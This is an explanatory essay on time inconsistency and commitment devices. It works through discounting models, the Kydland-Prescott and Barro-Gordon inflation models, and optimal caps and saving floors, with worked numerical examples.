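# Rigid Rules or Discretion: When Commitment Devices Improve Outcomes under Time Inconsistency

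## What time inconsistency is, and what a commitment device does

In Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and still get home. The sorceress Circe has described the heap of bones around the Sirens and, in the version at Perseids, has told him to stop his men's ears with wax and what they should do if he pleads with them. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and, in the translation at Perseus, an online library of classical texts, to bind him "more tightly still" if he begs them to set him free. When he hears the song, he learns nothing new about the danger, but his wishes change. He had himself tied up because he expected this change.

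Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* if it is best when the planner makes it, but the planner prefers something else when the time comes to act, despite having learned nothing unforeseen. For example, a smoker may plan to quit after the weekend, then prefer to keep smoking when Monday comes. Similarly, a government may vow never to pay ransoms, then prefer to pay when it has hostages to get back.

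Someone who foresees this problem can adopt a rule or keep their discretion. *Discretion* means choosing what looks best at each moment. A *rule* is a course of action settled before the moment of choice. A *rigid rule* prescribes the same action whatever happens and is hard to revise, while a *state-contingent rule* prescribes different actions for different circumstances. Ulysses's ropes were close to a rigid rule, and he would have drowned if the ship had struck a rock. "Keep me tied unless we hit a rock" would have been state-contingent and safer, provided that the crew checked for rocks themselves and ignored what he said about them.

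Stating a rule does not make anyone keep it. For that, the planner needs a *commitment device*, which someone adopts to change later behaviour by removing an option or making it less attractive. The ropes remove an option, while a bet with a friend leaves it open but makes the person pay for taking it. *Time Consistency*, a Money and Banking primer on the problem in public policy, makes nearly the same distinction when it calls a policy time-consistent if a future policymaker lacks the opportunity or the incentive to renege. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) grade personal devices from hard, such as a savings account on which the saver forfeits interest for missing an instalment, to soft, such as an account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", where the only penalty for raiding it is a bad conscience. They leave out devices aimed at other people, such as the doomsday machine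 in *Dr. Strangelove*. A wider definition that includes these is more useful for governments, because a government often binds itself to change what others expect of it, and the narrower one would exclude most of the interesting cases.

### Preferences that shift with time

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not follow it, even if income and desires turn out exactly as expected. The reason is how people discount, meaning how much less weight they give to a pleasure or pain because it is in the future. Suppose someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is a birthday, its weight stays the same as the weeks pass. If the weight depends on how far off the date is, it will probably rise as the day approaches, and the person will reconsider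 any plan that traded that day against others.

Strotz called the one exception the harmony case. If each day of delay shrinks a payoff's weight by the same proportion, so that a payoff *t* days away has weight *k* to the power *t*, the relative weight of any two dates never changes, and the planner still prefers the original plan when reconsidering it later. Strotz saw no reason to think that people are born discounting this way.

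Economists most often depart from constant discounting by assuming *present bias*, which gives extra weight to the present over every future date, so that preferences can reverse as a date approaches. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is ordinary discounting per period and β, a number below 1, is a single markdown on everything in the future. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, introduced the idea with a choice between a fifteen-minute massage now and a twenty-minute massage in an hour, followed by the same two options pushed back a week. Someone with present bias will tend to take the shorter massage today but book the longer one for next week.

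Suppose β is one half and δ is 1, and a task costs 4 on day 1 and yields 6 on day 2. On day 0 both amounts lie in the future and count half, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the planner resolves to do it. On day 1 the cost is immediate and counts in full while the benefit still counts half, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the planner puts it off, even though the task itself hasn't changed. If it can wait, doing it tomorrow is again worth +1, so the planner makes the same resolution and may keep doing so indefinitely. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), which uses exercise as the task, gives the general condition that this reversal happens whenever the benefit exceeds the cost and the cost exceeds β times the benefit (here, 6 > 4 > 3).

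Steady discounting cannot produce this. If each day of delay multiplied value by 0.9, the task would be worth 1.26 on day 0 and 1.4 on day 1. A much heavier discount could make the task not worth doing, but it would do so on both days.

An immediate penalty of more than 1 for skipping the task fixes the problem, because it makes doing the task the better choice on day 1. The planner on day 0 can willingly agree to this penalty, since the planner will never have to pay it. If the penalty only arrives on day 2, it has to exceed 2, because the planner on day 1 will discount it as well.

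Whether people adopt a commitment device depends on whether they foresee their own time inconsistency. Ericson and Laibson call a planner *sophisticated* if she correctly foresees her later preferences, and *naive* if she believes that the bias will be gone tomorrow and so sees no use for a device. Strotz called a person who never notices the inconsistency a "spendthrift". Those who do notice can precommit, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. Strotz used a device himself, taking his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, and giving up the interest. Laibson added assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, which by his count made up over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994. That figure is weak evidence of how much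 people want to be bound, since, as he acknowledged, they also hold such assets for the returns.

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

### Other people's expectations

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that time inconsistency would affect even a patient, public-spirited government, not only individuals with present bias.

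Suppose that society does best if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their considerable expense. The government says it will not protect any house on the plain. If people believed this, no sensible person would live there and no levees would be needed. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Everyone has acted reasonably given what came before, yet the result is worse than if the government had banned building.

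The government in this story is not short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott say outright that myopia is not the cause. At every date it weighs the whole future correctly. By the time it decides about levees, though, it can no longer influence the builders, because they have already built. In the two-period version of the argument, let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the government's policy in period 2. A government with discretion takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

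(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, made before anyone acts, has a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, through expectations, multiplied by the value of that behaviour to society. Discretion does no harm if either factor is zero, but on the flood plain both are nonzero.

Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if the government always did this, inventors would have little reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose such a policy, yet they thought economists were recommending its equivalent for managing inflation and unemployment.

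Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, retell the flood-plain story as one about disaster relief, with examples of two kinds of rule. "No flood relief, period" is a rigid rule, which a constitutional amendment might make credible. A state-contingent rule might pay each victim up to 10 per cent of the property's pre-flood value. The rigid rule denies help even to people who did nothing foolish, such as those flooded by a river that seldom floods.

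The government's case differs from that of the planner with the task, who needs the device to make herself do something unpleasant on day 1. If people believe the government will refuse, they don't build the houses, and it never has to refuse anybody. If it does have to refuse, the commitment has already failed at its main purpose, and carrying it out is painful and, taken by itself, pointless, so people are right to doubt a bare announcement.

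### A change in who decides

Plans can also fail because someone else takes over. Strotz imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest divides an estate's income each year, then dies and leaves the next eldest in charge. Each brother cares about the others but has his own favourites. The brother in charge can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or he can be extra generous to his favourites while he has the chance.

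Strotz offered this as a picture of one person, whom he described as "an infinity of individuals" spread over time. The same mathematics can describe one person or a series of people. Laibson took his weights of 1, βδ, βδ² from Phelps and Pollak's model of how one generation values the welfare of the next, and reinterpreted the generations as one consumer's successive selves.

The comparison works less well in politics. An election can put people with different aims in charge of policy, and Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately alters what the public expects, and therefore what it does. Money and Banking notes that, constitutional obligations aside, no government can commit its successors to a particular policy. A government that tries is overruling people who may simply disagree with it, and whom voters may have chosen for that reason, rather than guarding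 against its own future weakness. This is part of why the political theorist Jon Elster later doubted that the Ulysses story fits constitutions.

### Telling temptation from learning

People also abandon plans for good reasons, so a broken plan is not in itself a sign of time inconsistency. If the planner in the earlier example learns on day 1 that the benefit of the task that costs 4 will be 3 instead of 6, the planner drops it. The planner of day 0 would have done the same with that information, since at half weight the task is worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. A change of plan reflects learning if the earlier self would approve it knowing everything the later self knows. Otherwise, the planner has given in to temptation or, where a new person is in charge, the two planners disagree.

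A change of plan can respond to real news and still fail the test. If the benefit falls to 5, the planner on day 1 drops the task, which is now worth −4 + 2.5 = −1.5. Given the same information, the planner on day 0 would still want it done, because from day 0 it is worth −2 + 2.5 = +0.5. The two disagree whenever the benefit is between 4 and 8, even if the information is new. Below 4 both would drop the task, and above 8 both would do it.

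Ericson and Laibson formally define preferences as consistent when what a person wants now for a later date, in each possible state of the world, matches what she will want on that date in that state. A twisted ankle is part of the state, so skipping the gym because of one is not inconsistent. Ericson and Laibson also suggest asking people in advance what they would like to choose if a particular event happened, and telling them the answer is not binding.

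In the flood plain example, the earlier government would also build the levees if the houses were already finished, because its preferences never changed. We therefore have to ask about its policy while builders are still deciding whether to build. At that point, it would reject a policy of protecting whatever they build.

An outsider who sees only the change of plan may be unable to tell whether it reflects time inconsistency. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 per cent did when they got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. This looks like temptation, but a perfectly consistent person could behave similarly. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) give the example of someone who has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day and preferring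 the healthy snack by 5 units, and who otherwise prefers the unhealthy one by 1. A week ahead, she doesn't know which it will be, so she does better to order the healthy snack (an expected gain of 1 against 0.8). On the day, she switches four times out of five, and her earlier self would have agreed every time. In the journal version (2026), Strack and Taubinsky conclude that for a common class of preferences, such data rule out consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which researchers rarely see. They can learn more when they can measure the value of both choices against something stable, such as money far in the future.

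The test also relies on the earlier self's judgment, which is open to question. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. If she judged the costs and benefits correctly before setting out, the contract helps her. But memories of pain fade, and at mile seven she may know more about the pain than she did when she made the promise. In that case, the contract makes her run when she should walk. Giving the earlier self full information is supposed to solve this problem, but it is not obvious that anyone can be told how much something hurts.

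Strotz doubted that there was an answer in principle to whether a person's wishes today or next year should count. He settled for the practical answer of trusting people's judgement, provided they know the facts, when all the dates involved are far off, as when they decide how much to save and spend starting a couple of years from now. The planner on day 0 is in this position. She gives the cost and the benefit the same weight, so she compares 4 with 6.

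## How a fixed rule can beat a well-meaning decision-maker

Plosser (2016), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks that monetary policymakers who defended their "optionality" overlooked people's expectations, which caused the trouble on the flood plain. In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, he recalls their argument that discretion could never do worse than a rule, because a policymaker with discretion can always do what the rule would have prescribed.

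Showing how much discretion costs, and when it costs more than a rigid rule, takes some algebra. Economists usually work it out for inflation.

### The inflation model

Kydland and Prescott assumed that unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. One reason is that firms and workers settle wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Expected inflation doesn't have this effect because wages already allow for it.

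Kydland and Prescott made their point with a diagram. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, put explicit costs on inflation and unemployment and solved for the result. The version below uses output instead of unemployment and adds a shock. It is a simplified form of the one Lars Svensson solved in a comment on Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, a review of the debate. Output is

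x = p − pᵉ + e,

where x is output relative to its normal level, p is inflation, and pᵉ is the inflation people expected (the superscript is a label, not a power). The shock e averages zero and has variance s². People form their expectations before the shock arrives, and the policymaker acts after seeing it.

The policymaker wants to keep the following loss small:

p² + L(x − k)².

Inflation and deflation are both costly, and so is output that misses its target. L is the weight on output, and k is how far the target lies above normal output, which measures the temptation to push output up.

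In Barro and Gordon's explanation, a well-meaning policymaker wants more than normal output because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, which makes normal output too low. Stokey gets a similar result from households that each set their own wage. As a producer, a household wants a high wage for itself, and as a consumer it wants everyone else's to be low. Surprise inflation erodes all the wages at once, and every household would be better off if all of them could be fooled. The loss above is therefore the public's own, and the policymaker has no other motive.

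### What happens under discretion

By the time the policymaker acts, people have already formed their expectations, so the policymaker treats pᵉ as given. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to p is zero:

p + L(p − pᵉ + e − k) = 0, which gives p = L(pᵉ + k − e)/(1 + L).

Suppose L and k are both 1 and there is no shock, so that p = (pᵉ + 1)/2. If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker chooses 0.5, and output rises by 0.5. But people can work this out. If they expect 0.5, the policymaker chooses 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, the policymaker chooses 0.875. The policymaker chooses the inflation people expect only when they expect 1. At that point, the harm from a little more inflation would outweigh the benefit of the extra output.

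In general, people's expectation has to match what the policymaker will do on average, so pᵉ = L(pᵉ + k)/(1 + L), and therefore pᵉ = Lk. Putting this back into the formula for p gives

p = Lk − Le/(1 + L) and x = e/(1 + L).

Average inflation is Lk, which economists call the *inflation bias*. Average output is zero, the same as if the policymaker had not tried to raise it. The policymaker does reduce the effect of shocks on output, because the second term in p moves inflation in the opposite direction to the shock. With L = 1, half of each shock still reaches output.

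The average of p² is L²k² + L²s²/(1 + L)², and the average of L(x − k)² is Lk² + Ls²/(1 + L)². Together they come to an expected loss of

L(1 + L)k² + Ls²/(1 + L).

### Why good intentions don't help

When people expect inflation, a policymaker who cares about the public will deliver it, because refusing would do more harm. Suppose L = k = 1 again, with no shock, and people expect inflation of 1. If the policymaker delivers it, output is normal and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If the policymaker chooses zero inflation, output falls to −1, two units short of the target, and the loss is 4. Barro and Gordon compare advising stable prices in this position to advising firms to produce more output from the same inputs.

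Suppose instead that people trust the policymaker and expect zero inflation. Keeping inflation at zero gives a loss of 1, while raising it to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a policymaker who wants to benefit the public will break that trust. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) ranks the outcomes in the same order, from lowest loss to highest: cheating on people who expect a rule (0.5 here), keeping the rule (1), and discretion (2). Cheating only works on people who don't understand the policymaker's incentives, and once they do, trying to cheat results in a loss of 2 for everyone.

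The result under discretion is worse when the policymaker cares more about output. Raising L from 1 to 3 raises average inflation from 1 to 3 and leaves average output at its normal level. This is the reasoning behind proposals to appoint central bankers who care more about inflation than the public does.

### Comparing the rules

Suppose the policymaker has to keep inflation at zero whatever happens, and everyone knows it. People then expect zero inflation, output is x = e, and the expected loss is L(k² + s²). This rule removes the inflation bias, but it stops the policymaker from cushioning shocks.

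A state-contingent rule can keep average inflation at zero and still respond to shocks as discretion does. Inflation under such a rule is its average, pᵉ, plus a response d to each shock e, where d averages zero. The expected loss is then (pᵉ)² + Lk² plus the average of d² + L(d + e)². Average inflation only adds to the loss because people expect it, so the best rule sets it to zero. The best response to each shock is d = −Le/(1 + L), the same as under discretion. The Lk² term remains because no policy can raise average output when people know the policy.

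| Policy | Expected loss | L = k = 1, s² = 1 | L = k = 1, s² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | L(1 + L)k² + Ls²/(1 + L) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Rigid zero-inflation rule | L(k² + s²) | 2 | 4 |
| Best state-contingent rule | Lk² + Ls²/(1 + L) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Relative to the best state-contingent rule, discretion costs an extra L²k², the square of the inflation bias. The rigid rule costs an extra L²s²/(1 + L), because it leaves the shocks alone. The rigid rule therefore beats discretion exactly when

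(1 + L)k² > s².

With L = k = 1, the rigid rule and discretion do equally well when the variance of the shocks is 2. When the variance is 1, the loss under discretion is 1, from needless inflation, and the loss under the rigid rule is 0.5, from not responding to shocks. When the variance is 3, the loss under discretion is still 1, but the loss under the rigid rule is 1.5.

L appears on the side of the condition that favours the rigid rule, so caring more about output strengthens the case for a rule that ignores output. This happens because a higher L increases the loss from ignoring shocks, but increases the loss from temptation faster. If L rises to 3 with k = 1 and s² = 3, the loss is 14.25 under discretion and 12 under the rigid rule, so the ranking reverses.

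The condition also depends on the variance of the shocks, and a few rare disasters can account for most of that variance. Suppose there is no shock in 97 years out of 100, and in the other three e is either +10 or −10 with equal chance. The variance is again 3, so with L = k = 1 discretion is better on average. But in each of the 97 years without a shock, the loss is 1 under the rigid rule and 2 under discretion. Someone who compared the two policies over a few decades without shocks would probably choose the rigid rule by mistake.

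All of this assumes that people believe the rigid rule. If they expect inflation of 1 and the policymaker keeps it at zero, the loss in a year without shocks is the 4 calculated earlier, the same as for the conscientious policymaker with no rule.

Barro and Gordon (1981) argue that a rule need not be less flexible than discretion, because a policymaker who can make binding promises could promise almost anything, including a detailed response to events. They treat discretion as the case in which the policymaker and the public cannot make long-term agreements. Their argument fairly describes the state-contingent rule, which is better than both discretion and a rigid rule whenever k and s² are both nonzero. It is less helpful when nobody can write or enforce anything better than a rigid rule, and the policymaker must choose between that and discretion.

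### Why state-contingent rules are seldom available

One difficulty with the best state-contingent rule is that it requires the policymaker to make good times worse. Suppose L = k = 1 and the shock is equally likely to be +1 or −1. After the bad shock, the rule prescribes inflation of 0.5. After the good shock, it prescribes inflation of −0.5, which lowers output from 1 to 0.5, even though everyone wants an output of 1. Zero inflation in the good year would give a loss of zero instead of 0.5.

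Barro and Gordon (1983) describe this as having to "bite the bullet". If the policymaker skipped the contraction in good years but kept the inflation in bad years, people would come to expect average inflation of 0.25. Inflation in bad years would then surprise them less and raise output less, and the average loss would rise from 1.5 to about 1.69. The contraction is therefore worthwhile as part of the rule, but once a good year arrives, the policymaker has an incentive to drop it.

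Whoever enforces the rule also has to know which shock occurred. Economists call facts *private information* when the decision-maker can see them at the moment of choice but the rule's author or enforcer cannot verify them. The algebra so far holds even if the policymaker knows no more than the public. As Barro and Gordon point out, people need only have signed their contracts or bought their bonds before the news arrives. But if only the policymaker can see the shock, the rule has to rely on the policymaker's report.

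We then can't expect the policymaker to report the shock honestly. When people expect zero inflation, the policymaker would like to choose L(k − e)/(1 + L). The state-contingent rule prescribes this rate for a shock of e − k, so the policymaker does best by claiming a shock that is worse than the real one by k. In an ordinary year with L = k = 1, this means reporting a shock of −1 and allowing inflation of 0.5. Since the policymaker can justify any inflation rate by reporting the right shock, a rule that relies on the policymaker's own report amounts to discretion, and people will expect the same inflation as if there were no rule.

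Basing a rule on public facts doesn't entirely solve the problem. Svensson argues that in any realistic model, the best response depends on too many things for outsiders to verify in practice, so committing to it is very difficult or impossible. One compromise is a rule that depends on only a few things. The best-known example is the Taylor rule, which sets the central bank's interest rate using inflation and the gap between actual and normal output. Outsiders could check whether a bank had followed it, but Svensson noted in 2002 that no central bank had committed to a simple rule like this.

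Plosser is more hopeful about simple rules because they often give good results in many different economic models. People therefore need not agree on one model before adopting a rule. He suggests that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publish what several such rules would prescribe and explain why its own decision differs. This would make departures from the rules more visible, but policymakers would still have discretion, since he does not ask the Federal Reserve to bind itself to a rule.

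### Could central bankers just resist the temptation?

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, rejected the assumption that a central bank with nothing to bind it will inevitably produce an inflation bias. He argued that the bank can keep average inflation low and still respond to shocks, because the two are separate matters. Economists call this proposal "just do it". In the formula for inflation under discretion, p = Lk − Le/(1 + L), the bank would drop the first term and keep the second. If this worked, the bank would achieve the loss of 1.5 in the table without a commitment device, and it would not have to choose between losses of 2.5 and 2.

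Svensson replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had presented a model in which "just do it" is an equilibrium. With the numbers above, a trusted bank that resists in a year without shocks has a loss of 1, when giving in would have reduced it to 0.5. The bank needs a reason to resist, and people need a reason to believe that it will. The best candidate Svensson knew of was a model he had built with Jon Faust, in which people infer the bank's aims from its behaviour. If they can see that behaviour clearly, giving in does more damage to the bank's reputation, but reputation is then serving as the commitment device.

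McCallum is right that the bias isn't inevitable, since people do sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking. But a central bank's resolve to resist the temptation to inflate helps only if the public knows about it, because a bank that resists while people expect inflation of 1 does worse than one that gives in.

Alan Blinder, an economist who had served on the Federal Reserve Board, thought that central bankers did not have the temptation. Ireland, in another comment on Stokey's review, writes that Blinder suggested in *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government* (1997) that Federal Reserve officials had in practice behaved as if k were zero. Svensson finds the same explanation in Blinder's 1998 book. Officials who think this way aim for normal output and leave it to others to raise that level.

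If the bank uses k = 0 in its calculations, discretion gives zero average inflation and the best response to every shock. Even if the public still wants more output, so that its loss is measured with k = 1, that loss is now 1.5 when the variance is 1. With the bank's k at zero, the left-hand side of the condition (1 + L)k² > s² is zero, so the rigid rule never beats discretion if there are any shocks.

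Ireland reads McCallum as making the same proposal as Blinder, but Svensson finds no support for this in McCallum's paper. The difference matters because a banker who follows McCallum has to refuse an opportunity every year, while the banker Blinder describes doesn't want it.

Barro and Gordon anticipated Blinder's solution in a footnote to their 1981 paper, where they observe that society could get zero inflation under discretion by giving the policymaker preferences that treat normal unemployment as ideal. They present this as one of several ways to get the benefits of a rule, for anyone who already accepts that commitment is desirable. Svensson, who thinks Blinder was broadly right, concludes that a commitment to objectives is more realistic than a commitment to particular responses. On this view, the bank commits to a goal but keeps its discretion over how to pursue it.

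Somebody still has to keep the objective in place. McCallum made a related point about contracts that would penalise a central bank for inflation. If the government is also tempted to inflate, it will be tempted not to enforce the contract, so the contract only moves the problem from the central bank to the government. He repeated both arguments in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*. The argument about contracts also applies to Blinder's solution, because a government that wants more output can look for a central banker who will aim for it.

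Apart from any effect on output, surprise inflation benefits governments by reducing the real value of their debt. Barro and Gordon (1983) put American public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion. That is more than the roughly $8 billion the Federal Reserve's creation of money brought in over the whole year. A central banker who is content with normal output may therefore still face government pressure to create surprise inflation.

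### How the argument held up

Barro and Gordon (1981) wanted to explain why inflation had been so high and to recommend a cure. In their model, the temptation to create surprise inflation is stronger when normal unemployment is higher, and they noted that economists generally thought normal unemployment had risen in the United States over the previous ten to fifteen years. They also predicted that average inflation would rise when a country abandoned a restraint such as the gold standard.

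By 2002, when economists met to discuss Stokey's review, inflation had come down, and Svensson thought the inflation bias seemed to be gone. He believed Blinder's account was the best single explanation. If countries had instead lowered inflation by appointing central bankers who cared less about output, output should have varied more in low-inflation countries, but it did not.

Others at the meeting doubted that the temptation explained much of the rise and fall in inflation. Greg Mankiw suggested that central bankers had overestimated normal output in the 1970s and underestimated it in the 1990s. If so, policy improved through luck, which Mankiw acknowledged would be bad for the literature on rules and discretion. Robert Barsky thought the Federal Reserve might simply have learned over time that it could not hold unemployment below its normal rate. We cannot tell which explanation is right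 from one episode in one country, and Alberto Alesina proposed looking at other countries. The history shows that central banks can bring inflation down while keeping a good deal of discretion, but it is weak evidence that temptation caused the inflation.

Even a bank that does not want extra output may do worse under discretion than under commitment. In the model above, discretion responds to shocks in the best way, but this is partly because the model lasts only one period. If firms consider future inflation when they set prices, a bank can reduce inflation today by promising to stay strict after a shock has passed. Once it has passed, a bank with discretion has no reason to keep the promise. Ireland describes the result as a bank that stabilises unemployment too much and inflation too little, which economists call *stabilisation bias*. Svensson accepted that this problem remained but said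 that nobody had firmly established its size.

Stokey thinks many of the main theoretical questions have been resolved. She finds the same problem in taxes on capital and default on public debt. But she suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests, not from the time inconsistency of a well-meaning government.

She therefore revives an older argument for rules, which Milton Friedman made in 1948 and which Barro and Gordon had set aside as irrelevant. In her model of capital taxation, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. Investors fear the short-sighted government even while the far-sighted one is in office, so the far-sighted government has to distort its policy to reassure them. If a short-sighted government is likely enough, a simple tax rule can improve outcomes. It restrains the short-sighted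 government a great deal and the far-sighted one only a little, though it gives up some insurance against bad times that a more complex tax could provide.

Stokey's argument doesn't assume that a well-meaning government is tempted, so it would hold even if Blinder were right about central bankers. However, the rule must be well designed, and a short-sighted government may write the rule itself.

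## How much discretion the best rule leaves

A rule can fall between rigidity and full discretion by forbidding some actions and letting the decision-maker choose among the rest, as a spending limit does. The central bank in the inflation model could justify any inflation rate by misreporting the shock, but whoever enforces a limit does not need such reports, because they only have to see the action and check whether the rule permits it.

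Whoever writes a commitment rule has to decide which options to leave open to someone who will later be biased but better informed.

### The simplest case

Suppose the right action equals a state s, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the decision-maker ever sees s, and they want to choose s + b, where b is positive and measures their bias. The loss to the rule's author is the square of the gap between the action and s.

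Under full discretion the action is always too high by b, so the loss is b². Under a rigid rule the best single action is ½, and the loss is the variance of the state, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If these were the only choices, the author should prefer discretion when b is below about 0.29 and the rigid rule when it is above.

Now suppose the author sets a cap at m and permits anything up to it. When s is below m − b, the decision-maker chooses s + b as before, and the loss is b². When s is higher, the decision-maker chooses m, and the error m − s runs from b down to −(1 − m). Adding up the squared errors over all states gives an expected loss of

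b²(m − b) + [b³ + (1 − m)³]/3.

The derivative with respect to m is b² − (1 − m)², which is zero at m = 1 − b. Putting this back gives a loss of

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

This holds for b up to ½. When b reaches ½, the cap is also ½ and the decision-maker hits it in every state, so the cap is the same as the rigid rule.

| Bias b | Best cap | Share of states in which it binds | Loss with best cap | Loss under discretion | Loss under rigid rule |
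|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.25 or more | 0.083 |

When b is 0.1, the cap improves on discretion by about 13 per cent, and the rigid rule does far worse than either. When b is 0.3, the rigid rule beats discretion, but the best cap has a loss about 35 per cent lower than the rigid rule's. When b is 0.4, discretion does far worse than the other two, and the cap still beats the rigid rule by about 10 per cent because it leaves some freedom in the lowest fifth of states. Full rigidity is best only from b = 0.5, well above the 0.29 at which it overtakes discretion.

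The cap of 1 − b binds for states between 1 − 2b and 1, whose average is also 1 − b. The cap is therefore the action the rule's author would choose knowing only that the state was in that range.

Forbidding actions in the middle of the range would not help. If the rule banned actions between 0.4 and 0.5, people who wanted 0.42 would drop to 0.4 and people who wanted 0.48 would rise to 0.5. If states are evenly spread, these movements cancel on average, so the bias stays the same, but the actions fit the state less well. A floor would be worse because it would raise actions that are already too high.

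### A minimum level of saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, applied this kind of reasoning to a saver who expects both temptation and news. She should fix her future spending completely if she expects only temptation, and keep every option if she expects only news. Amador and colleagues treat her earlier self as an employer deciding how much to delegate to a better-informed employee, her later self. They trace this problem to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation to managers.

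The saver divides her money between spending now, c, and spending later, k. A *taste shock* θ, which only she can see, determines how much spending now is worth to her. It might be high because her boiler has broken. Before she knows θ, she wants to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the satisfaction she gets from spending at each date. Once she knows it, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, where β is the markdown on the future from the model of present bias. Dividing through by β shows that the later self with shock θ behaves exactly as the earlier self would with the larger shock θ/β.

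Suppose the largest possible shock is 1.5 and β is 0.8. A later self with a shock of 1 spends as if it were 1.25. The earlier self thinks this is too much, but she could not tell from the spending alone, because a shock of 1.25 is possible. A later self with a shock above 1.2 wants to spend more than the earlier self would under any possible shock, because 1.2/0.8 is 1.5. The rule can safely forbid spending that much. This is why Amador and colleagues find that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, at least when shocks have an upper limit.

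The floor should start to bind below 1.2. Amador and colleagues show that it should bind from the shock where θ/β equals the average of all the shocks at or above θ. Like the cap, the floor is set at what the earlier self would choose for the average case in which it binds.

Suppose the saver has 100 to divide, U and W are both logarithms, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0.8, she must save at least 44, and this floor binds when θ is 1 or higher, which happens half the time. Under the worst shock, θ = 1.5, her earlier self would want her to save 40, so the floor makes her save 4 too much. Without the floor she would save 35. With β = 0.6, the floor rises to 48 and binds about 86 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, it reaches 50 and always binds, so she has no discretion left.

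She could do all this by putting 44 into an account that she cannot withdraw from until the later date and using the rest as she likes. Field trials are needed to find out whether real savers want such accounts or gain from them.

### When a floor is enough

A floor with complete freedom above it is not always the best rule. Sometimes it is better to also remove a range of options in the middle, because the increases and decreases in spending that cancelled in the cap example need not cancel here. If many savers have shocks near the bottom of the affected range and few near the top, removing the range makes most of them spend less, which the earlier self likes, and only a few spend more.

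A floor is enough only if shocks don't become rarer too quickly as they get larger. Amador and colleagues' exact condition is that, wherever the floor doesn't bind, a 1 per cent rise in θ never reduces the density of shocks by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent. This limit is 6 per cent for β = 0.8 and 3.5 per cent for β = 0.6. If the condition fails, no floor by itself is optimal.

Many common distributions meet the condition, and the evenly spread shocks above meet it for any β. The condition is also easier to meet when temptation is mild, so a saver who is only slightly tempted to spend probably needs just a floor, while one who is severely tempted may need an unusual menu.

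### Penalties that waste money

So far the saver has kept whatever she did not spend. To discourage false claims, a rule could also make her throw some money away if she claims a great need. Economists call this *money burning*. Amador and colleagues found that it could help when there are three possible shocks, but claimed that it is unnecessary when there are only two, or for the savers at the floor.

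In 2013, Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected both claims in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that wasteful penalties can be part of the best rule even with two shocks, and that with a continuous range of shocks the penalty can fall on the people with the greatest needs.

For example, suppose someone has 100 to divide between spending c and keeping k. She values the result at 10√c + k in ordinary times and at 30√c + k in an emergency, which happens one time in ten. Her earlier self would like to spend 25 in ordinary times and everything in an emergency. Her later self multiplies k by 0.4, so she wants to spend as much as she can in both situations. If the rule wastes nothing, she will spend the most it permits in either case. The best such rule lets her spend 36, and its average value is 136.

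Suppose the rule instead lets her either spend 25 and save 75, or spend 64 and forfeit the other 36. In ordinary times her later self values both options at 80, so she is willing to save. In an emergency she values them at 180 and 240, so she spends the 64. The average value to her earlier self is 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 240 = 136.5, slightly better than any rule that avoids waste.

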